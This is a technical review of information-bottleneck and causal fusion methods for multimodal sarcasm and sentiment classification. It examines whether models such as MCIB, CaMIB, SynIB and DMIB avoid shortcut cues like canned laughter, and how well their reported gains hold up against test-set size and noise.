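Wang and colleagues compared MCIB with other bottleneck models and with two models that have no information penalty, TBJE and a gated baseline. TBJE is a transformer in which the modalities attend to one another, and the gated baseline is Ray and colleagues' original MUStARD++ model. The per-modality bottleneck follows the design of L-MIB. The scores are weighted F1.

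| Model | Shortcuts in the first figure | With shortcuts | MUStARD++R | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIB | laughter | 76.85 | 75.64 | −1.21 |
| MCIB | laughter, speaker | 75.75 | 75.64 | −0.11 |
| Per-modality bottleneck | laughter | 69.39 | 68.21 | −1.18 |
| Pairwise bottleneck | laughter | 70.98 | 70.42 | −0.56 |
| ITHP | laughter, speaker | 70.93 | 68.27 | −2.66 |
| TBJE | laughter, emotion | 71.82 | 68.75 | −3.07 |
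| Gated baseline | laughter | 70.98 | 70.03 | −0.95 |
| Gated baseline | laughter, speaker | 71.38 | 70.03 | −1.35 |

The test set appears to have about 240 clips, the size of one MUStARD++ fold. Weighted recall equals accuracy, and nine of the ten recall figures in the ablation study match a whole number of clips out of 240. For example, MCIB's 75.83 on the cleaned data is 182 clips. At that accuracy the standard error is about 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues describe their results as averages over five runs, but such an average would match a whole number of clips only about one time in five, so these figures look more like single runs.

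The changes in the table are small relative to that error. The largest is about seven clips, and most are three or fewer. They also don't separate models with a bottleneck from models without one. The fairest comparison is among the four models whose first figures used laughter alone. Of these, MCIB drops the most, by 1.21 points, and the gated baseline, which has no bottleneck, drops by 0.95. ITHP and TBJE have the two largest drops overall, but their first figures also used speaker or emotion labels.

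MCIB's drop may be smaller than it looks. Its accuracy fell from 76.30 to 75.83, a difference of about one clip. The weighted F1 of 76.85 is probably an error, because weighted F1 can't noticeably exceed accuracy when the two classes are nearly equal in size.

Wang and colleagues interpret the table as evidence that MCIB neither relies on shortcuts nor overfits to them, while most conventional methods do. Their best support comes from the three models that had both laughter and speaker labels, where MCIB lost 0.11 points, the gated baseline 1.35 and ITHP 2.66. But MCIB scored lower with the speaker labels than without them, so by this measure it would be robust partly because it did not benefit from the labels. The difference between MCIB's loss and ITHP's is about six clips.

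Some of the models that gained most from the extra labels have no score on the cleaned data. ABCA-IMI, which detects inconsistencies between modalities, rose from 70.90 to 75.20 with speaker labels. FIES, which uses sentiment and emotion, rose from 71.45 to 74.29 with emotion labels. Those gains are larger than most of the drops in the table and suggest that the labels help models built to exploit them.

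MCIB differs from the gated baseline most clearly in its overall score, which is 5.9 points higher on the original data and 5.6 points higher on MUStARD++R. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the test clips, the standard error of MCIB's lead would be about 2.9 points. The lead is probably real, but it is almost the same size with or without the shortcuts.

### Where the higher level comes from

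The ablation study on MUStARD++R suggests that the input features matter most. MCIB uses a speech-alignment tool to match the audio and video features to individual words.

| Version of MCIB | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 75.64 |
| Simple feed-forward network in place of the transformer | 74.32 |
| Pairs in the opposite direction | 74.03 |
| Without word-level features | 71.19 |
| Text only | 70.98 |
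| Video only | 69.99 |
| Audio only | 68.97 |

Without word-level features, MCIB is 0.8 points ahead of the pairwise bottleneck and 1.2 ahead of the gated baseline, or two to three clips. It's unclear from the main text whether the baselines also had word-level features. If they didn't, most of MCIB's lead with those features could come from better inputs. This is more plausible because *Sarcasm in Sight and Sound* (2023) reported new best scores on MUStARD++ after changing the pretrained encoders and keeping a gated attention design like the original baseline's.

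The ablations also don't remove the compression penalty or replace the conditional reward with an ordinary one. The results are compatible with a useful conditional objective, but they can't show that it was responsible.

Some evidence favours the fusion design as a whole. Wang and colleagues started from the observation that adding audio to text often introduces as many errors as it fixes. In MCIB, combining three modalities scores 4.7 points above text alone, or about 11 clips, whereas the same step gained 0.4 points in the original experiments of Ray and colleagues. It is less certain which modality in each pair should be primary and which auxiliary. The better arrangement leads by 1.6 points, or four clips, and the paper's text reverses the roles given in its own labels.

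Word-level alignment may also explain why trimming the clips had so little effect. MUStARD++R cuts each clip at the end of the last word. If MCIB's features cover only the stretches in which someone is speaking, laughter after the last word never reached the model, even on the original data. MCIB's scores on the original and trimmed clips would then come from nearly identical inputs, and the small gap between them would not be evidence of what the bottleneck discards.

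GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, two general-purpose models that have since been superseded, come close to MCIB in the published table, scoring 75.19 and 73.73 on MUStARD++R. But their figures, like SpeechPrompt's, fit the F1 of the sarcastic class alone, not a weighted average. GPT-4o's precision and recall match 100 detections among 117 sarcastic clips, with 49 false alarms. On a test set of 240, its accuracy would be about 72%, three points below MCIB. Both models did better without the characters' names (GPT-4o scored 71.74 with them), and Wang and colleagues suggest that the names may mislead the models.

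### Training with laughter and testing without it

Wang and colleagues removed the shortcuts from the data, so a score on MUStARD++R can't show that an objective would have discarded them. That matters because researchers can remove only the cues they have noticed, while a bottleneck might also discard the ones they haven't.

Comparing a model trained and tested with laughter to one trained and tested without it measures how much the laughter improves accuracy. In the artificial example, accuracy would drop from 95% to 80% for any objective that keeps the text when it is the only cue available. This drop doesn't show how a model trained with laughter would behave if the laughter were removed after training.

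Finding that out requires training on the original clips and testing on the trimmed ones. In the example, the model with both cues would then label every trimmed clip sincere and score 50%, even though the text cue is still there and reliable. SpeechPrompt's results on MUStARD++R look a little like this, since it flagged only 34 of about 238 clips as sarcastic. The main paper doesn't make clear whether SpeechPrompt was retrained on the trimmed audio.

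Wang and colleagues ran cross-training experiments between the two datasets, but the conference paper gives no numbers and refers readers to the extended version, whose main text refers them to an appendix. The useful result there would be how much performance each model loses when it trains on MUStARD++ and is tested on MUStARD++R. If MCIB lost clearly less than the gated baseline, with both using the same word-level features, that would be good evidence that its objective reduces reliance on laughter. The arithmetic above gives no reason to expect this, since the audio–text pair rewards the model for keeping any laughter that its features contain.

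## Bottlenecks with causal or counterfactual terms

Compression tends to keep any cue that predicts the training label well, so some researchers add a term meant to separate causes from shortcuts. Each such term needs information about which cues are causal.

### Invariance across environments

An environment is a set of data with its own correlations, such as the clips from one show. Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Ahuja and colleagues extend, accepts a representation only if a single predictor on top of it is the best possible one in every environment. Suppose the text cue agrees with the sarcasm label on 80% of clips in each of two shows, while laughter agrees on 95% in one show and 70% in the other. On the pooled clips, laughter looks like the better cue, at 82.5%. But the probability of sarcasm given laughter is 0.95 in the first show and 0.70 in the second, so no single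 predictor is best in both, and laughter fails the condition. Text meets it because the probability of sarcasm given the text cue is 0.80 in both shows.

The method works only if the relationship between laughter and the label differs across shows. With one show, the constraint excludes nothing, because any representation has a best predictor for a single dataset. If laughter agreed with the label on 95% of clips in every show, it would satisfy the constraint as easily as text does, and sitcoms do share the laugh-track convention. The training loss must also score probabilities. A classifier scored only on its yes-or-no answers should follow the laughter in both shows, since 70% agreement still beats guessing, so the constraint would accept laughter.

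Ahuja and colleagues add a bottleneck because some shortcuts pass the invariance test. In one of their examples, the label is a genuine bit that random noise sometimes flips, and there are two spurious bits, a noisy copy of the label and a noisy copy of the genuine bit. The copy of the label contains information about the flips in an amount that varies between environments, so invariance excludes it. The copy of the genuine bit adds no information about the label once the genuine bit is known, so invariance allows a representation that stores both. The bottleneck removes this second copy because storing it adds entropy without improving prediction.

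The combined objective picks the predictor with the lowest output entropy among invariant predictors whose average error stays below a threshold. In training, it becomes a sum over environments e:

Σₑ [Rᵉ + λ·‖∇Rᵉ‖² + γ·variance of the output],

where Rᵉ is the error in environment e. The gradient is with respect to a multiplier on the classifier's output, fixed at 1. If rescaling the output would lower the error in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty rises.

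The proof for partially informative features covers linear regression and requires more than 2d sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of input features. The MUStARD features that Xiao and colleagues used have 3,099 entries per clip, so the theorem would require more than 6,198 environments, about nine times the number of clips in the dataset. This condition is sufficient, and fewer environments may work in practice. Ahuja and colleagues tested with three and six environments.

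The results with so few environments are mixed. On a regression problem with partially informative features and three environments, the combined method had a mean squared error of 11.68, compared with 13.36 for ordinary training and 10.42 for a model trained with the spurious features shuffled. On a partially informative classification problem, no method did better than chance with three environments. With six, the average error was 0.33 for ordinary training, 0.14 with invariance alone and 0.19 with both penalties, though the spread between runs was about as large as the gains. On a fully informative problem with six environments, the bottleneck alone had an error of 0.02 and the combination 0.43. Adding the invariance penalty can undo the bottleneck's gains, even though the theory guarantees the combination in both the partially and fully informative cases.

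Javidian uses causal knowledge in place of extra environments. His encoder receives only the target's Markov blanket: its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Once the blanket is known, no other variable adds information about the target. The method's guarantee assumes that the relation between the blanket and the target stays the same at test time. For example, if producers add canned laughter because a line is sarcastic, the laughter is an effect of the label and belongs to the blanket. The encoder would keep it, and the model would fail on a show with no laugh track.

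### How CaMIB splits a representation

MUStARD and CMU-MOSI do not come with labelled environments or a causal graph, so the Causal Multimodal Information Bottleneck (CaMIB) of Jiang and colleagues tries to separate causes from shortcuts within a single training set. They assume that the fused representation mixes causal features, which determine the label, with shortcut features, which merely accompany them. The model has four steps:

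1. A variational bottleneck compresses each modality, as in L-MIB.
2. A self-attention layer runs over the compressed tokens of all modalities, and the model sums the result across modalities into a vector V, which Jiang and colleagues call an instrumental variable.
3. The model also fuses the compressed modalities into Zₘ. A small network gives each entry of Zₘ a mask value c between 0 and 1. The causal part is Z_c = c·Zₘ and the shortcut part is Z_s = (1 − c)·Zₘ.
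4. The model adds the causal part of one clip to the shortcut part of another, and it must still predict the first clip's label.

The training loss is

L_causal + λ₁·(‖Z_c − V‖² + L_uniform) + λ₂·L_recombined.

L_causal is the error when predicting from Z_c. L_uniform pushes predictions from Z_s towards a distribution that carries no information about the label, and L_recombined is the prediction error in the fourth step. The recombination imitates backdoor adjustment, which averages a prediction over all values of a confounder so that the confounder's link with the cause no longer affects the result.

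This formula leaves out the bottleneck term, which has its own weight, β. The paper's equation applies β to the prediction term, but Jiang and colleagues report that too small a β leaves noise in the representation, which makes sense only if β multiplies the compression term. If it does, the compression weight on CMU-MOSI is 10⁻⁴, which is probably too small to remove a useful cue.

The other terms don't favour genuine cues over shortcuts either. In the canned-laughter example, the intended split puts text in Z_c and laughter in Z_s. Predicting from text alone leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label, and recombination leaves the same amount, so the two prediction terms add up to 0.722 × (1 + λ₂). If Z_c instead holds both cues and Z_s is empty, the total falls to 0.230 × (1 + λ₂). L_uniform is zero in this case because an empty Z_s predicts nothing, and swapping empty shortcut parts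 between clips has no effect. The exact objective is therefore lower when Z_c includes the laughter, whatever the values of λ₁ and λ₂.

The mask doesn't fully separate information either. A sigmoid function produces c, so c is never exactly 0 or 1. If an entry of Zₘ is 2 and c is 0.9, the causal part contains 1.8 and the shortcut part 0.2. Both are scaled copies of the entry, so a network that has learned the scale can recover it from either one.

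### The attention vector as an instrument

An instrumental variable helps estimate the effect of X on Y when a hidden confounder influences both. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual two conditions, that the instrument is independent of the confounder and that it affects Y only through X. A lottery that decides who gets a treatment is a standard example, because the draw doesn't depend on the patients' health.

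CausalIB, a model by Hua and colleagues, adds random noise to a network's internal features, and this noise is independent of the image by construction. Under a standard one-step attack that altered the pixels of handwritten digits, CausalIB was 81.1% accurate, against 66.1% for a plain variational bottleneck. But the noise changes only the network's prediction, not what the image shows, so it can be used to measure how strongly the network uses a feature but not whether the feature causes the true label.

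CaMIB's V doesn't meet the first condition. The attention layer computes V from the same tokens that contain the shortcut, so if an audio token encodes laughter, V will generally depend on the laughter too. The alignment term then pulls V and Z_c together, so V also comes to contain whatever is in Z_c.

Jiang and colleagues argue that training makes V sensitive to Z_c and independent of Z_s. Their derivation shows that gradient descent raises a token's attention score when attending more to it would reduce the loss, and they treat such tokens as causal features. The gradient calculation is correct, but the step from reducing the loss to being causal is assumed, and spurious cues such as laughter also reduce the training loss. V also can't be exactly independent of Z_s, since Z_s and Z_c are scaled copies of the same entries. V is better understood as an attention summary that the causal part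 has to match. This may be a useful regulariser, but V isn't an instrument in the usual sense.

They also give a reason to expect causal features to stand out. Citing earlier work on graph-structured data, they say that the global properties of a multimodal input determine its causal structure, while single modalities and local details do not. This assumption may often be right for sentiment, where a single word can mislead. A laugh track is a counterexample, since it can run through a whole clip and match the words and faces.

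### Why one training set is not enough

Changing the loss cannot remove this difficulty in general. Two datasets can have identical statistics, with one cue that agrees with the label on 80% of clips and another that agrees on 95%. In the first dataset, the 95% cue might be canned laughter and the 80% cue the speaker's tone. In the second, the 95% cue might be the tone and the 80% cue the lighting on set. An algorithm that receives only the numbers must treat both datasets alike, so if it discards the shortcut in one, it discards the genuine cue in the other. To tell the shortcut from the genuine cue, it needs outside information, such as several environments, a causal graph or an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

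Jiang and colleagues also test CaMIB on UR-FUNNY, a dataset of TED talks in which a line counts as a punchline if the transcript marks audience laughter after it. Laughter therefore defines the label in UR-FUNNY, while in MUStARD it only tends to accompany the label. The sound of laughter would be an excellent predictor in both datasets, and nothing in the training data indicates that only the UR-FUNNY model should be allowed to use it.

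In practice, the architecture provides some of the missing information. Networks learn some cues faster than others, and a mask or recombination step can change which cues they learn. A method like CaMIB may therefore reduce reliance on shortcuts in a particular dataset even if it cannot identify causes in general, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### The shifted version of CMU-MOSI

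Most of the evidence comes from a test of whether models rely on shortcuts in the text, introduced in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In CMU-MOSEI's training clips, for example, the word "movie" appears more often with negative labels than with positive ones, so a model may learn to treat it as a sign of dislike.

They built test sets in which the correlations between words and sentiment differ sharply from those in training. To make the difference as large as possible, they used an adapted form of simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to a candidate test set. It keeps changes that increase the difference and also accepts some that don't, with decreasing probability, to avoid getting stuck early. The CMU-MOSI split has one version for two-class labels and one for seven-class labels. Its test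 part contains 12 videos, or roughly 280 clips at the dataset's average of about 24 per video.

CLUE subtracts a counterfactual prediction instead of using a bottleneck. It assumes that text affects the prediction through a direct path, which carries word shortcuts, and an indirect path through the fused representation, which is assumed to be reliable. An extra text-only model learns the direct path during training. At test time, CLUE estimates what the prediction would be if the fused representation were blank and only the text remained, and subtracts this from the full prediction. The method depends on the outside assumption that the shortcuts are in the words, so it would leave in place a cue like canned laughter, which would reach the prediction through the fused representation.

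The table gives Acc2 with neutral clips included. Self-MM is a conventional fusion model. GEAR gives less weight to training clips that look biased, and MulDeF combines a causal adjustment in training with a counterfactual correction at test time. In the CaMIB paper's table, the row with 79.5 belongs to ITHP, since the paper reports that CaMIB, at 82.8, leads ITHP by 3.3 points.

| Model | Information bottleneck | Causal or counterfactual term | Standard test | Shifted test | Drop |
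|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-MM | no | no | 84.0 | 76.7 | 7.3 |
| ITHP | yes | no | 86.1 | 79.5 | 6.6 |
| CLUE | no | yes | – | 78.8 | – |
| MulDeF | no | yes | – | 79.8 | – |
| GEAR | no | yes | – | 80.5 | – |
| MMCI | no | yes | 87.4 | 81.2 | 6.2 |
| CaMIB | yes | yes | 88.2 | 82.8 | 5.4 |

Every model scored on both tests loses between 5 and 7 points on the shifted one, and CaMIB loses the least. Its lead over ITHP grows from 2.1 points on the standard test to 3.3 on the shifted one. Jiang and colleagues read this as evidence that the causal terms improve generalisation. The larger lead is consistent with that reading, but the extra 1.2 points correspond to about three clips. The full 3.3-point lead corresponds to about nine clips, and its standard error would be about 1.9 points if the two models disagreed on a tenth of the shifted test set.

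The papers on CaMIB and MMCI come from the same group, and both report ITHP's results on the shifted test. They list the same Acc2 for ITHP, but its seven-class accuracy is 43.0% in one and 41.3% in the other, a difference as large as CaMIB's Acc2 lead over MMCI. ITHP, MMCI and CaMIB use DeBERTa, while the figures for CLUE, GEAR and MulDeF come from earlier papers and probably use older text models. That may be why ITHP, which has no causal term, scores higher than CLUE.

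Tuning also complicates the comparison. CaMIB's weight λ₂ is 0.3 on the standard test and 0.9 on the shifted one, and λ₁ differs between the two versions of the shifted split. Jiang and colleagues found that seven-class accuracy on the shifted data dropped markedly at λ₂ = 0.8, just below the 0.9 they chose. With so few test clips, this drop is probably noise, and picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score.

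The split mainly tests shifts in word–sentiment correlations, as the MMCI paper acknowledges. All of these models perform worse when those correlations change. The split doesn't deliberately change the audio or video, so it can't show whether a model relies on a speaker's face, a background or a laugh track. Choosing clips for their unusual pairings of words and sentiment may also select clips that are harder to judge, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

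### Causal terms without the bottleneck

MMCI, introduced in *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), uses causal terms without an I(X;Z) penalty or an instrumental variable. It represents a clip as a graph whose nodes are moments in the text, audio and video. A small network gives each connection two attention scores that add up to one, a causal score and a shortcut score, and these produce two representations. As in CaMIB, the shortcut representation must not predict the label, and the causal one must predict it even when combined with shortcut features from another clip.

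On the shifted test, MMCI beats ITHP by 1.7 points, about half of CaMIB's lead. It also beats SuCI, another causal model, by 0.9 and 1.3 points in the two tests that train on one of CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI and evaluate on the other. MMCI approximates a causal intervention by combining each clip with shortcut features from other clips. Using each clip's own shortcut features instead lowers Acc2 on the standard test by only 0.8 points, or about five clips.

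The MMCI paper also describes individual clips in which ITHP seems to follow a shortcut and MMCI doesn't. In one, the speaker wears black, and black clothing appears in 13 positive and 8 negative training videos. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time, so this is a very weak shortcut, and ITHP's mistake may have another cause. According to the paper, the constraint on shortcut features cannot guarantee a perfect separation, and a visualisation shows that those features still distinguish clips with strong sentiment.

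An ablation of CaMIB is consistent with MMCI's results. Without the bottleneck on each modality, CaMIB scored lower on the standard CMU-MOSI test but still beat L-MIB. Jiang and colleagues conclude that causal methods alone can outperform purely bottleneck-based ones. The result suggests that most of CaMIB's advantage over L-MIB comes from something other than compression. But the standard test doesn't penalize shortcuts, so the result is not evidence that the causal terms remove them. The version without a bottleneck also has about 3.6 million more parameters than the model without any of CaMIB's additions, including an attention layer that mixes modalities. Removing the alignment with V hurt accuracy more than removing most other parts, as one would expect if that attention layer were simply a good way to fuse the modalities.

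On MUStARD, CaMIB's accuracy was 7.05 points above ITHP's and 1.47 points above the next best model's. If the test set had 68 clips, about a tenth of the dataset, the 1.47-point gain would amount to one clip. The comparison does not control for canned laughter or the speaker's identity.

### Penalising confidence when a modality is masked

*SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that models often take shortcuts by relying on cues that work within one modality and neglecting synergy. On this assumption, a model that stays confident after losing a modality is probably using such a cue.

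For two modalities, the loss has a prediction error on the intact clip and a penalty for each corrupted version of it:

−log q(y|x₁,x₂) + λ·[KL(q(·|x̃₁,x₂) ‖ r) + KL(q(·|x₁,x̃₂) ‖ r)].

Here x̃₁ is modality 1 with some features replaced by noise, and r is usually the uniform distribution, which gives every label equal probability. The derivation starts from I(X₁;Y|X₂), the information about the label that modality 1 adds to modality 2. Kontras and colleagues point out that the resulting loss is a substitute for that quantity and is not guaranteed to bound it. Despite its name, the Synergistic Information Bottleneck limits how much a prediction may depend on partial input and has no penalty on I(X;Z), the information the representation stores about the input.

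The choice of features to corrupt matters in SynIB. A random mask replaces each feature with a fixed probability. A learned mask first finds the smallest set of features whose removal makes a single-modality classifier fail, and SynIB then corrupts all the others. Any confidence that remains must therefore come from the features the single-modality classifier needs. In synthetic data, an oracle mask can corrupt exactly the features that carry the synergy.

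Partial information decomposition shows what this loss prefers. Suppose the labels are balanced, the mask hides a whole modality, and the model gives the best probability that its remaining input allows. Minimising the loss is then the same as maximising

I(X₁,X₂;Y) − λ·[I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y)],

which at λ = 1 equals S − R, synergy minus redundancy. A clash between words and tone carries no penalty and survives at any λ. Any cue that works alone is penalised, whether it is genuine or not. In the canned-laughter example, the best choice keeps both cues when λ is below 0.20 and laughter alone when λ is between 0.20 and 1. SynIB can therefore drop the genuine text cue before the laughter, as compression does.

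The penalty also depends on the model not detecting masked input. A network that could detect a missing modality might make uncertain predictions only then and still rely on the laughter in intact clips. For random masks, Kontras and colleagues make detection harder by drawing the replacement noise from a distribution that matches the features' running mean and variance.

### The spurious XOR test

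Kontras and colleagues tested resistance to shortcuts on artificial data, with 300 training examples and 30,000 test examples. The label is the exclusive or of two hidden bits, one in each modality, so neither bit predicts it alone. Modality 1 also has six features that track the label in training. At test time, those features take the values that go with label 0, whatever the true label is. A model that relies on them entirely will always answer 0 and be right half the time.

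A model without SynIB fell to chance once the strength of the spurious cue reached 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the cue determines the training label exactly. At a strength of 1, the test accuracies were:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 0.50 |
| SynIB, random mask | 0.68 |
| SynIB, learned mask | 0.83 |
| SynIB, oracle mask | 1.00 |

The large differences are the clearest demonstration among these methods that a training term can steer a network away from a shortcut. All four models were nearly perfect on validation data that still contained the cue, so a developer with only that data could not have told them apart.

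However, the ordinary model was trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 10⁻³, while the SynIB versions used 0.0003 and 10⁻⁵. Both settings can affect which cue a network learns, so they may explain some of the gap. The random, learned and oracle masks shared the same settings, so the gap between them suggests that precise masking matters. The random mask's results also varied a lot, from 0.58 to 0.78 across three runs.

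The data also fit SynIB's assumption perfectly, because every cue that works alone is spurious and the only genuine cue is synergistic. The result would reverse if the genuine cue were in the words alone and the shortcut existed only in a combination of modalities. Kontras and colleagues warn that a model that integrates modalities better can still inherit biases from its training data and fail when the data change.

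### SynIB on real clips

To see whether SynIB learns synergy outside synthetic data, Kontras and colleagues measured accuracy on the test examples that every single-modality model got wrong. On MUStARD, SynIB with the learned mask scored 52.9% on this subset, 7.8 points above the best baseline. On the whole test set, it scored 64.1% and the best baseline scored 60.3%. The subset is 12.7% of the test set, or about 17 clips if the test set is a fifth of the 690 clips. Kontras and colleagues consider the same number too few for firm conclusions on CMU-MOSI.

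The best baseline on the MUStARD subset, an ensemble that averages the single-modality predictions, also has a puzzling score of 45.1%. If every single-modality model is wrong about a yes-or-no label, their average is wrong too, so the ensemble should score zero, as it does on CMU-MOSI. The ensemble's models must differ from the ones that defined the subset, perhaps because they come from different training runs. At least some clips in the subset evidently don't require several modalities.

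To test a task that requires synergy by design, Kontras and colleagues altered CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions. They replaced the audio of some clips with audio expressing a contradictory emotion, such as an angry voice over a happy face, and labelled these clips "ironic". When there were half as many ironic clips as clips of a typical emotion, SynIB reached an F1 score of 21.7 on the ironic class, against 18.3 for ordinary fusion. With equal numbers, ordinary fusion scored higher, with 39.7 against 35.3. The spreads between folds are 4 to 12 points in most of these cases, so neither difference is reliable.

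This dataset may also contain a shortcut that SynIB can't penalise. The procedure chooses the new audio by emotion and doesn't require it to come from the same actor. A model could then label a clip "ironic" because a man's voice accompanies a woman's face, without reading any emotion. The mismatch can't be detected from the voice or the face alone, so a model that used it would become uncertain when either was masked, which is the behaviour SynIB rewards.

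## Noise, missing modalities and generalisation

The argument for compression is clearer for noise than for shortcuts, because storing noise never improves prediction. A similar but less direct argument applies to modalities that are missing at test time and to the gap between a model's error on training clips and on new ones. Methods that address these problems usually change several things at once, so their gains may not come from discarding information.

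### Noise that is present in training

In medicine, datasets are small and many measurements are irrelevant or missing. *Dynamic Multimodal Information Bottleneck for Multimodality Classification* (Fang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model for such data, DMIB, which encodes each modality as a feature vector and concatenates the vectors into f. Two linear layers then compress f into a narrower vector and expand it into f*, with dropout randomly switching off entries during training. Half of the training steps also blank out one modality so that the model cannot depend on any single one.

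DMIB's stated objective rewards I(f*;Y) and penalises the superfluous information I(f;f*|Y). Fang and colleagues don't optimise it directly, because mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors. Instead, they rely on the narrow layer and dropout to filter the features. The loss has no term for how much f* retains from f, which makes DMIB closer to an attention bottleneck than to MIB.

The loss does have a term for keeping information. One classifier predicts the label from f and another predicts it from f*, and the sufficiency loss is

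KL(p(y|f) ‖ p(y|f*)).

If the first classifier gives a patient a 90% chance of dying and the second gives 60%, the loss for that patient is 0.23 nats. The loss is zero when the two classifiers always agree. If they always agreed and their probabilities were exact, f* would contain as much information about the label as f. An unfiltered copy of f would give zero loss too, so this term cannot remove noise. It also preserves shortcuts, because a second classifier that must agree with the first has to follow any spurious cue that the first one follows.

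Fang and colleagues tested DMIB on 566 hospital patients with COVID-19, predicting death within ten days from a CT scan and up to 18 clinical measurements. Age was the most informative measurement, and several others were missing for at least 30% of patients. The noise test replaced age with a random integer between 0 and 100. The table gives the AUC of DMIB and four other fusion methods. Prediction from the CT scan alone reached an AUC of 0.77.

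| Fusion method | CT and age | CT and 7 measurements | CT and all 18 | CT and random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIB | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Projection to a shared space | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Learned weight for each modality | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Concatenation | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Channel attention | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The random number barely lowered DMIB's AUC, but it lowered concatenation's by only 0.03. That drop is smaller than the standard error of each AUC, which is about 0.045 because the test set has only about 113 patients. On a second COVID-19 dataset, with noise in place of the clinical data, DMIB scored 0.71 for predicting severity and 0.80 for diagnosis. Concatenation scored 0.71 and 0.81, and CT alone scored 0.71 and 0.80. Channel attention fell to 0.56 and 0.50. These results are better evidence that attention overfits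 small datasets than that a bottleneck filters noise. The noise was also present in training, as in the noise test of the Double Information Bottleneck, so every model could have learned to ignore it.

The evidence for DMIB is stronger on redundant features. With all 81 clinical variables in the second dataset, it reached 0.82 for severity and 0.89 for diagnosis, against 0.77 and 0.85 for concatenation. The ablations suggest that the gain depends on the sufficiency loss, which protects label information. On the first dataset, the AUC was 0.83 without the bottleneck, 0.83 with the bottleneck but no sufficiency loss, and 0.86 with both. Accuracy in classifying breast cancer subtypes was 81.4%, 81.1% and 86.0% respectively, with spreads of less than a point. The bottleneck alone therefore brought no improvement, and the sufficiency loss may work partly as a regulariser, by making two classifiers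 agree.

### A narrow channel with a reward for retention

*Denoising Bottleneck with Mutual Information Maximization for Video Multimodal Fusion* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2023; not the OMIB team) introduces Denoising Bottleneck Fusion, which also limits capacity through its architecture. As in the attention bottlenecks of Nagrani and colleagues, the modalities exchange information only through a few shared vectors, two for CMU-MOSI and four for CMU-MOSEI. The fused representation Z is the text representation after four layers of this exchange.

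A channel this narrow could lose useful evidence, so the model also has three InfoNCE terms. They train Z to match the text, audio and video features of its own clip rather than those of other clips in the batch. This raises a lower bound on I(X;Z), the quantity an information bottleneck penalises. The terms do not use the label, so they reward keeping any information that distinguishes clips. The pitch of a speaker's voice may distinguish them as effectively as the speaker's tone.

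On CMU-MOSI, excluding neutral clips, the full model had an F1 of 86.9, compared with 85.3 without the InfoNCE terms and 83.6 with ordinary fusion in place of the narrow channel. These drops correspond to about 10 and 21 clips. On CMU-MOSEI the three scores were 86.2, 85.6 and 83.8. The narrow channel matters more than the information term on both datasets, as it did in the Double Information Bottleneck.

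Despite the model's name, none of its tests adds noise to the input. The evidence for denoising comes from How2, a set of instructional videos with written summaries. The model concentrated its attention on a few frames much more than a baseline did, and its summaries had a higher ROUGE-1 score (word overlap with a reference summary), 70.1 against 68.0. The concentrated attention shows that the model ignores most frames, but those frames may have contained useful information as well as noise.

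### Noise that arrives at test time

*Robust* usually means that a model can handle corruption it was not trained on. The most useful test of this is in *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, which re-runs several bottleneck models on the same features with noise added at different strengths. The paper also proposes its own model, RCE.

RCE compresses each modality separately, as L-MIB does, but its latent vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. For each clip and modality, the encoder outputs a direction and a concentration κ, which sets how closely the latent vector stays to that direction. At κ near zero, the vector could point anywhere and carries almost no information about the clip. The penalty is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the sphere, which grows with κ and so discourages high confidence in a modality. The fusion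 step gives more weight to modalities with a high κ. This should help if corrupted input leads to a low κ, but training on clean audio and video does not guarantee that it will.

Noise strength runs from 0 to 10, and each kind of corruption affects a random half of the clips. Text corruption replaces each token with a probability of a tenth of the strength, so at strength 10 no original words remain in the affected clips. Audio and video corruption adds Gaussian noise that, at strength 10, is as large as the features' standard deviation. The audio and video noise appears only in the test data, but the text noise can also appear in training. The table gives Acc2 on CMU-MOSI without neutral clips. KAN-MCP is another sentiment model with a bottleneck. QMF, PML and HME weight modalities by their estimated uncertainty.

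| Model | Type | Clean | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MIB | bottleneck | 87.3 | 85.7 | 76.2 | 42.0 |
| ITHP | bottleneck | 88.4 | 86.1 | 79.2 | 69.3 |
| OMIB | bottleneck | 88.9 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 43.1 |
| KAN-MCP | bottleneck | 88.9 | 85.8 | 77.7 | 42.3 |
| RCE | bottleneck | 89.3 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 72.8 |
| QMF | uncertainty | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 68.1 |
| PML | uncertainty | 88.1 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 44.1 |
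| HME | uncertainty | 88.1 | 86.6 | 80.3 | 67.5 |

At noise strength 1, the bottleneck models lost between 1.7 and 5.3 points and the uncertainty models lost between 1.5 and 2.0, so the bottleneck models as a group are no more robust to mild noise than the uncertainty models.

At strength 10, three of the four older bottleneck models collapse, probably because training failed, perhaps as a result of the text noise. KAN-MCP's accuracy of 42.3% and F1 of 25.1 are exactly the scores of a model that labels every clip positive. Some test clips are uncorrupted, and a model that had learned the task would still classify most of those correctly. ITHP has the same all-positive score under the mildest level of another kind of noise, which replaces some values with extremes, yet it reaches 61.8% under the strongest level.

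The models that did not collapse do not handle the noise well either. A model that is right on 87% of the clips with intact words and labels all the others negative, the more common class, would score about 72.5%, almost the same as RCE. On CMU-MOSEI, all eight models score between 73.5% and 75.4% at this noise strength.

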